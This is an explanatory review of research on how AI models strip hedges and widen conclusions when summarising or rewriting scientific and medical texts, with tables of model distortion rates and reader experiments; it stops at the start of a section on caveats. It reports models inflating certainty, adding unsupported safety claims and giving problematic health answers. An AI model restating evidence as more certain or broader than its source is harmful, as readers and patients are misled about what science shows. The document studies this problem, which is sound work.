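# How AI systems that drop scientific uncertainty affect what the public believes

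## How scientific uncertainty is put into words, and how it gets lost

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to summarise research papers, put medical reports into plain language, or ask what science has found about a food or a drug. Scientists rarely state a finding without qualifying it. They write that a treatment "may" help, that it helped "in this sample", or that the evidence "suggests" a benefit. These words and phrases are called hedges, and they limit how far the writer commits to a claim. AI systems often drop or weaken them. Changing one hedge matters little, but making the same change across millions of answers might leave the public surer of many things than the evidence allows.

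In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "certainty distortion" for a change in expressed certainty when a model rewrites a text and should preserve its meaning. The rewrite can express more certainty than the original (certainty inflation) or less (certainty deflation), and most of the models they tested inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The harm from losing a hedge depends on why the author included it.

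### Why a single finding is uncertain

Researchers study a sample of people to draw a conclusion about a larger group, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. This sampling error is the part of scientific uncertainty that statistics handles best. Researchers report it as a 95% confidence interval, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes as the bounds within which the true effect plausibly lies. One of the paper's examples compares a reduced dose of steroids with the standard dose in vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. There were 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the reduced dose, and the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. The best estimate is that the reduced dose prevents deaths, but the data are also compatible with it increasing them.

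Recruiting more patients narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove bias caused by the study's design. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. In an observational study, people who choose to take a vitamin may also be richer or less ill than those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference. GRADE, a scheme that more than 100 organisations have adopted for rating medical evidence, therefore starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies usually at low, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, if their results disagree, if the estimate is imprecise, if the patients or outcomes differ from those in question, or if unwelcome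 results probably went unpublished.

The last of these, publication bias, hides failures and also tends to exaggerate the effects that are published. Journals favour results that pass a conventional threshold of statistical significance, and a small study passes it only when the effect it observes is large. Some studies pass because luck pushed their estimate up, and repeats of those studies will tend to find smaller effects. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Most of the repeats had enough data to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. The findings of 49.3% of the papers held up, and the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies but 0.10 in the repeats.

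A failed replication does not prove the original result false. The replication can miss a real effect by chance, or its design can differ in a way that matters. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, and thirteen different criteria gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Still, someone who knows only that one study in these fields found a positive result has reason to think the odds are roughly even that a second team would find it again.

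### How authors signal doubt

Authors have several means of passing this on. They hedge the verb, name the people they studied, give a range in place of a single number, or write "associated with" where they cannot show a cause. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, sorted the possibilities into six aspects of a finding about which a writer can sound sure or unsure:

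- a number ("approximately 250 individuals")
- the extent of a change ("a moderate increase")
- a probability ("possibly associated")
- a condition ("if the medicine can be made shelf-stable")
- the authors' own framing ("we suspect" against "we conclude")
- a suggestion about what to do ("patients probably need more")

They then asked trained annotators to rate how certain each of about 1,500 findings sounded. Doubt about a probability or a suggestion lowered the rating sharply, but doubt about a number or an extent barely changed it. The count of hedge words correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55), partly because some sentences express doubt without any listed hedge word, such as "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." So a restatement can keep every "roughly" and "about" and still sound much more certain than the original if it drops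 the doubt about a probability or a suggestion.

Medicine has gone furthest in defining the words used to express uncertainty. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) gives reviewers a template. A treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably" or "likely" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, reviewers are to write that the evidence is very uncertain. Deleting "may" therefore raises a claim from low certainty to high. Most scientists do not follow this template, and even specialists dislike parts of it. Respondents to the survey behind it complained that "may" could equally mean "may not", and more than half rejected "suggests" as a wording for low certainty, though the final version kept it.

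A range and a "may" also express different kinds of uncertainty. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying science. A confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty. Santesso and colleagues point out that it does not account for bias in the studies, mismatched populations or unpublished results. A reader therefore cannot infer from the interval the doubt that "may" conveyed.

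### One sentence, restated three times

An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose an observational study compares women who take a daily walk with women who do not, and its abstract reads:

> "Among 2,000 women over 70, a daily walk may be associated with fewer hip fractures over five years (40 against 62 per 1,000; difference 22, 95% confidence interval 3 to 41)."

Three restatements follow, each made from the one before, and each keeping the figures in brackets:

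1. "Among 2,000 women over 70, a daily walk is associated with fewer hip fractures over five years."
2. "A daily walk is associated with fewer hip fractures over five years."
3. "A daily walk prevents hip fractures over five years."

A fact-checker who looked only at the topic and the numbers would pass all three.

Restatement 1 lacks only the word "may". The imaginary authors chose that word because nobody had repeated their study and they doubted their measurements, and the brackets don't reflect that doubt. A careful reader of the original might put the chance that a second study finds the same association at, say, 60%. After reading the restatement, the same reader might put it at 90% or more. Belem and colleagues saw a similar change when they had Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrase a real chest X-ray report. The radiologist had offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one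 of the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

Restatement 2 turns the finding into a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generics in science communication* that "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean some people, many or all. They found that lay readers take such sentences to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers do. A scientist may therefore write a generic in good faith and be misunderstood.

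Overgeneralisation means applying a finding to more people or conditions than the study supports. It can make figures misleading even when every hedge is kept. For example, a healthy 40-year-old man's risk of breaking a hip in five years can't fall by 22 per 1,000, because it is far lower than that to begin with. Santesso and colleagues also show that the absolute benefit depends on the starting risk. A relative reduction of 16% spares 3 people per 1,000 when the starting risk is 20 per 1,000, and 32 when it is 200 per 1,000.

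Restatement 3 turns a correlation into a cause. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, illustrate the problem with a correlation between wine and disease. Wine might raise the risk of disease, illness might lead people to drink more, or a third factor might cause both. Similarly, walking might strengthen bones, or frail women might walk less because they are frail. If frailty is the reason, a frail woman who takes up walking because of this restatement gains nothing and may fall more often. Sumner and colleagues coded causal language on a seven-step scale, with "is associated with" at the third step and "increases" at the seventh.

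Press officers and journalists were turning correlations into causal claims long before language models did. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities, and 668 news stories, with the papers they described. When the research was correlational, 33% of the press releases and 39% of the news stories made a stronger causal claim than the paper. A later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, put the figure for news at 49%. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, suggests that press officers afterwards took more care.

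Pei and Jurgens's result seems to contradict this. Across 6,586 findings, the news versions sounded less certain than the abstracts. Both results can be true, because a news sentence can sound tentative and still present a correlation as a cause. Sumner and colleagues coded causal wording in the main claim, whereas Pei and Jurgens used a trained model to score the overall certainty of a sentence. The model's scores matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.63).

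### Truth, tone, faithfulness and calibration

Discussions of AI and misinformation often confuse four properties. Whether a claim is true depends on the world. If a large trial later shows that daily walks do prevent hip fractures in everyone, the third restatement will have been true. It will still have been a bad report of the original study, because the people who relied on it had no good grounds for their confidence.

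How certain a text sounds depends on its wording, so readers can judge it without knowing the subject, but they often disagree. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, agreement was weak (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Any measured rate of inflated certainty is therefore somewhat imprecise.

A text that is faithful to its source can still mislead readers if the source overstates the evidence. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites a review of the 50 most-shared health articles, in which 34% of the academic studies overstated the evidence for a causal relation. A chatbot that copied such a study word for word would repeat the overstatement. Adding "may" would inform readers better, even though it would misrepresent how certain the study claimed to be.

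Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If the claims to which a system assigns 80% probability prove true about 80% of the time, the system is well calibrated at that level. But its text may not express that probability, so a system may write in flat assertions or hedge everything regardless of how well calibrated it is. Belem and colleagues tested whether models' agreement with a claim predicted how they altered its certainty, and found no meaningful relation. Better calibration might therefore do little to improve hedging in summaries.

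### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot might learn to drop hedges in either of the two broad stages of its training. In the first, pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in an enormous collection of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. The model eventually becomes able to continue a press release as readily as a journal abstract. In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores new answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Many developers also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such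 as mathematics and code. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model could absorb the confident manner of science journalism in pretraining, or that human judges could favour decisive answers, though they say their experiments do not settle the matter.

### The chain from source text to public belief

Van der Bles and colleagues break the communication of uncertainty down into who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. They open with the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official review later found that the dossier had left out, or failed to make clear, expressions of uncertainty in the original intelligence assessments. They believe the omission had a dramatic effect on public opinion. They may well be right, but nobody showed a comparable public a version that kept the caveats, so the size of the effect is a matter of historical judgement.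 Researchers can test more of these steps separately for chatbots.

| Link | What has to hold | Kind of study that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Source text to AI restatement | The system expresses more certainty, or makes a broader claim, than its source | Side-by-side comparison of sources and outputs, by human coders or a second model |
| Restatement to reader's belief | People believe the stronger wording more firmly | Experiments that assign readers at random to hedged or unhedged text |
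| One reader to many | Enough people get science and health information this way, and rely on it | Surveys and records of chatbot use |
| Public belief to its accuracy | The shift moves belief away from what the evidence warrants | Calculations that set beliefs against graded evidence or later outcomes |

If any link is close to zero, the whole effect is close to zero, however strong the other links are. For example, if readers pay no attention to "may", removing it doesn't change what they believe. The first link has to be assessed differently when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a paper. There is no single source to compare with the answer, so researchers have to judge it against the evidence as a whole.

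Dropping uncertainty can also make people's beliefs more accurate, meaning closer to what the evidence warrants. Some people doubt well-supported claims too much, and a blunter sentence would move them in the right direction. The effect of AI systems also has to be compared with that of what people would have read otherwise, which for many is a news story with its own distortions. Studies of preference data and of competition between developers bear on whether AI systems will drop uncertainty less often as they improve, or whether a preference for confident answers will sustain the problem.

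## Tests of what AI systems do to uncertainty when they restate research

The first step, in which an AI system restates a source text, is the easiest to study because researchers can compare the two texts directly. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one of overgeneralisation in summaries and the other of certainty distortion in rewritten sentences. In both, most models erred toward bolder claims. But the results conflict on some practical questions, and the models that did worst in one study did not always do badly in the other.

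### Summaries that widen a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles being summarized. Half the abstracts came from the four leading general medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. All the full articles reported clinical studies. They began in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

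Two coders read how each text worded its results. They classed its conclusion as generalised if they found at least one of these:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, because "lowers the risk" implies something lasting, whereas "lowered the risk" describes the people in the study
- a recommendation, such as advice that doctors should offer a therapy

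A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95).

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's authors concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the authors' conclusion.

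A generalised conclusion is not necessarily wrong, and the coders did not judge whether the evidence justified it. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained one, so Peters and Chin-Yee counted how many more summaries than originals did. The table shows this excess for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which originally had a generalised conclusion. The three columns correspond to three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

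| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
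| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The study's most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, which is the range across those three rows. The errors were overwhelmingly overgeneralisations. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o widened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3.

Across all the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its excess fell from 11 to 4.

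Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The table only partly supports this. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than the earlier models from the same companies, but ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek, given the plain request, both did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Their praise for Claude also needs some care. They report that no Claude model differed significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's excess of 20 is almost the same as the 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that did differ. A sample of 100 abstracts is too small to tell those two apart.

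The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with human-written summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, which were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean 4.85 times as many summaries had generalised conclusions. If 20% of the human summaries had them, for instance, about 55% of the models' summaries would. The ratio also varied widely between models. The paper's regression implies a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

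The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so they are a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate. Few people would otherwise have read an expert's summary, so the ratio of 4.85 probably overstates how much worse off the public is with a chatbot.

### Rewrites that sound more certain

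Belem and colleagues measured how sure a claim sounds rather than who it covers. They gave models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and asked for either a paraphrase or a sentence fit for *The New York Times*. They also gave them 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge, and asked for a paraphrase or a version in simpler language. The five main models were small or inexpensive: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All the tests took place between March and May 2026.

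There were too many pairs for people to compare, so another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged them. It received each source and its rewrite without labels and rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale, with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a tie if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the judge found the rewrite more or less certain than the source.

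The researchers checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. A typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, and the judge's correlation was 0.47. The judge therefore predicts the average reader at least as well as another reader would, but this is a weak test because the readers agreed so little with one another. In an earlier trial with simpler instructions, the researchers gave the judge 100 pairs designed to match in certainty. It found a shift in 13, 9 upward and 4 downward. Some of the measured distortion is probably noise of this kind, and the noise may lean in the same direction as the main result.

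The table shows the percentage of rewrites with any shift. The last two columns give the number of inflated rewrites for each deflated one.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
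| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it in both science and X-ray reports, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered it about equally often in science, but raised it much more often in X-ray reports. Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it equally often in science, but lowered it more often in X-ray reports.

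The high percentages include even slight shifts. When the researchers counted only pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news-style rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear shifts upward as downward. In a typical example, a paper's statement that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate became, in Claude Haiku 4.5's version, a statement that scientists "have discovered" this. Experiments on readers can test whether a change of that size affects what they believe.

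How the models changed a sentence's certainty depended heavily on how confident the original was. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative sentences and lowered that of 20 to 50% of the most confident ones. Some movement toward the middle is inevitable, because sentences at either extreme have little room to become more extreme. But the tentative and confident groups were the same size, so this limit alone cannot explain why the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

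Because people rarely ask a chatbot to rewrite a single sentence, Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase or summarise 500 whole abstracts, and used a version of the judge that first matches each claim to its counterpart. The models distorted 15 to 25% of claims in abstracts, a much lower rate than for single sentences. However, the distortions skewed more towards inflation, which was between 3.1 and 11.3 times as common as deflation and affected 11 to 23% of claims. These figures are the closest to everyday use, but nobody has checked this version of the judge against human readers.

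#### Repeated paraphrasing

Text is often reworded several times as it is passed on, so the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but inflation in X-ray reports kept increasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the X-ray report sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had deflated stayed about the same. One report's suggestion that there "could be" fluid around the lungs changed in small steps, first to "may be present" and then to "are present".

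X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings (4.84 versus 1.54), so repeated paraphrasing has more hedges to remove. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it. Their chains also used a single model and a single instruction throughout. In ordinary use, a person may edit a summary before passing it on, and the next system may have access to the original.

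#### Larger models

The researchers then tried larger models from three of the companies on two tasks, news-style rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. The share of distorted news rewrites fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It barely changed between GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%) and the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%). The larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray reports.

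The direction of the shifts is more surprising. Even when imitating a journalist, GPT-5.4, the largest GPT model tested, made scientific findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. It deflated 31% of its news rewrites and inflated 15.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to even, inflating 31.7% and deflating 24%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash still inflated about half. On X-ray reports, all three models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. GPT-5.4 inflated 16.2% and deflated 2.8%.

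OpenAI made the judge, but bias towards its own models is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest distortion rate. The researchers repeated the sentence-level analysis with an older, unrelated classifier. It detected less distortion overall, in 27 to 42% of news rewrites, but GPT-5.4 mini still had the lowest rate.

These were some of the newest models available in May 2026. The results do not cover models released from autumn 2026 onward, and GPT, Claude and Gemini differ too much from one another to support a confident guess about their successors.

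### The comparison with human writers

People also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues, citing three earlier studies of press releases, news and social media, report that human writers inflate around 30% of findings. This is close to the rates of overstated causal claims that Sumner and colleagues found. The five main models inflated an average of 26.7% of paraphrases and 39.7% of news-style rewrites. These rates are similar to the human ones, but the studies counted different things. A judge that counts every slight change of tone will report more inflation than a coder who looks for correlations restated as causes.

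Belem and colleagues also ran the same judge on human-written news for a more direct comparison. Their dataset pairs each scientific finding with a sentence from a real news story. The judge found a shift in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

Belem and colleagues rightly decline to treat their comparison of journalists and models as a controlled one. The journalists had the whole paper to work from, and perhaps an interview, and they had an editor and a story to fit. The models received one sentence and an instruction to write like a *New York Times* journalist, which may have led them to write more dramatically than most journalists do. The choice of sentences could also make the journalists look better than they are. The researchers kept only pairs that human raters had scored as closely matched in content, which would tend to remove the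 news sentences that had strayed furthest from the paper. A fair test would give people and models the same findings and instructions, and the researchers leave that for later work.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the models merely reproduce the average habits of science journalists. For a reader who would otherwise have seen a news story, the rate of distortion with an AI system could be anywhere from the same to two or three times as high.

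### Scope and certainty

The main studies seem to contradict each other on two practical points. The first is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased certainty distortion in scientific text by 9 to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain.

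The two results are compatible if a model's most probable wording is narrow in scope but firm in tone, because setting the temperature to zero removes random variation and leaves that default wording. The default may also have changed between the 2024 and 2026 models. The tasks differed too, since summarising an abstract, unlike paraphrasing a sentence, requires leaving things out. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Many chatbot apps do not let people change the temperature, so the disagreement matters more to companies than to readers.

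The findings on instructions also appear to conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking AI systems to avoid inaccuracies backfired. Belem and colleagues added instructions one after another to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

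The wording of the instructions explains part of this. The first two are general demands for accuracy, much like Peters and Chin-Yee's. They reduced inflation and deflation by similar proportions, so the upward lean remained. Only the request to preserve certainty brought the two close to balance. A model may respond better when told which property to preserve, and Peters and Chin-Yee never asked their models to keep the population or the tense. This doesn't explain why a general request for accuracy made scope worse when it made certainty slightly better. Even the best combination left some shift in about 40% of the rewrites. Those errors were more evenly split between inflation and deflation, which helps the average across many answers but does little for someone who reads only one.

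Both disagreements stem from a difference in what the researchers measured. In the invented hip-fracture example, dropping "may" changed only the certainty, and dropping the restriction to women over 70 changed only the scope. Peters and Chin-Yee would have flagged the change of scope but could have accepted the missing "may". They note that the overgeneralised summaries often contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may". In one of their examples, a trial found that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The coders counted this as an overgeneralisation because the tense changed from past to present, even though the summary had gained a hedge.

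Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, did badly on scope but relatively well on certainty. It was the worst of the ten models on scope, with 69 extra generalised conclusions per 100 abstracts. With single scientific sentences, it raised and lowered certainty about equally. With whole abstracts, it raised certainty more often than it lowered it, but it inflated only 12.3% of claims, the second-lowest share of the five models. One model is limited evidence, and no one has yet coded the same outputs for both properties, but it would be a mistake to add the two studies' rates together or to treat one as a check on the other.

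### Possible causes

Both research teams mention several possible causes, including the preferences of the people who rate answers during training.

Shortening is the simplest explanation for inflated certainty, but it is only a partial one. A model that has to be brief may cut hedges first, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated. However, among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still inflated about half.

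The news-style results are consistent with the idea that models learned the style of science journalism in pretraining. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to write for a newspaper raised its distortion rate by 26.7 percentage points over paraphrasing. Its rewrites, like Gemini's, tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find", and its rate rose by only 6.8 points. The idea explains the plain paraphrasing results less well, because the models altered the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of sentences even when they weren't asked for journalism.

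Familiarity might matter too. A model has probably been trained on many general claims about diet or psychology, and it may replace an author's careful wording with the usual wording. It can't have been trained on the shadow on a particular patient's X-ray, which would account for the lower rates on X-ray reports. But radiologists also have firm conventions for stating how sure they are, and a model could have learned those instead. If familiarity has its effect through the model's agreement with a claim, the lack of any relation between agreement and distortion is evidence against this explanation.

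Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have picked up the habit of generalising too far from the scientists' writing they were trained on. They also suggest that later training may damage skills a model already has, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. To explain the instruction that backfired, they compare the models to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking about it. They tested none of these ideas, and they warn against treating models like people when they make the comparison.

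### Abstracts that overstate and words for risk

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a chatbot may have access only to the abstract, and any overconfidence there can carry over into its summary. Thelwall (2026) examined this risk in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* He gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to score from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest score. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections scored about the same.

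Thelwall did not compare the scores with human judgements because the model's reading is the one that reaches the user. That is reasonable, but he did not have the model write any summaries either, so he could only infer that bolder abstracts lead to bolder answers. All eight journals also belong to one publisher, MDPI. If the pattern holds more widely, studies that judge faithfulness against the abstract will miss some of the lost uncertainty, because researchers had already removed it when writing the abstract.

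Sometimes a model has to put numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, lists of 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers scored how closely the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score and a penalty for phrases that a model never used.

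GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept to phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the numbers. Stating the key figures outright did not help, which suggests that the difficulty is putting uncertainty into words, not the arithmetic.

The scoring probably makes this look worse than it is. Even the vaguest forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might also have avoided "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead.

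Nonetheless, the result suggests that models do more than inflate certainty. The models tested here settled on a middling phrase however strong the evidence was, which would understate a firm result as readily as it overstated a weak one. Belem and colleagues saw something similar when their models toned down a fair share of the most confident sentences. Part of the apparent bias toward certainty may be a tendency to use a standard tone. If so, the most heavily hedged claims will lose the most hedging, and well-established ones may sound weaker than they should.

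### Answers without a source text

For health questions that people put to a chatbot directly, researchers have counted warnings or had experts grade the answers.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) searched the output of models released between 2022 and 2025 for medical disclaimers, which tell the user that the answer does not replace professional advice. They asked language models 500 medical questions and gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models that can interpret images. The share of language-model answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the image models, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

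Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use chatbots' medical advice, cites work that found them in about 70 to 100% of answers. Differences in prompting seem to explain much of the gap. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate was 1.3% with one style of prompt and around 70% with another. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* describes frequent but inconsistent disclaimers, and suggests that refusals to recommend a remedy depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the health complaint. Sharma and colleagues used the same kinds of material for every generation, so the decline they found is probably real for that material, but the 1% figure should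 not be generalized to all health answers.

A missing disclaimer also doesn't mean a missing hedge. A disclaimer such as "ask your doctor" is about the speaker's authority, while a hedge such as "may" is about the claim itself. A chatbot can state a weak finding as fact and then recommend a doctor, or describe the evidence carefully without recommending one. The decline in disclaimers is consistent with a general move toward a more confident manner, but it doesn't measure certainty inflation.

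An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 comes closer, because experts graded what the answers said. In February 2025 the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each field rated the answers. They found 49.6% problematic, meaning that someone who followed the answer without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, which they acknowledge may have raised the rate.

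BMJ Group's release on the audit, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, reports that the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and "few caveats or disclaimers", but it gives no count of caveats. It does give the number of refusals, which was two out of 250, both from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The audit supports the view that chatbots in early 2025 rarely declined to answer, but it can't show how often they left out a qualification that the evidence called for.

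The graders also treated some hedging as a fault. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the audit's criticism of "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims. If a chatbot tells someone that an alternative therapy "may" work as well as chemotherapy, when good evidence shows that it does not, the hedge makes the answer worse, even though a simple count of hedges would score the answer as cautious.

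## Experiments on readers of hedged and unhedged science claims

Researchers have tested whether readers pay attention to hedges by giving people the same science claim with and without qualifications. Humans wrote most of the texts, but the wording should affect readers in much the same way if they aren't thinking about who or what wrote it. Readers noticed the hedges in most of these experiments, but the effects on belief were smaller and less consistent. Few researchers checked whether the change brought belief closer to what the evidence warrants.

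### Caveats and how sure the researchers seem

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested caveats, whole sentences that limit a finding, in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. Press officers seldom include them. In 2011, major British universities and journals included a caveat against inferring a cause in 14% of the health press releases that might have warranted one.

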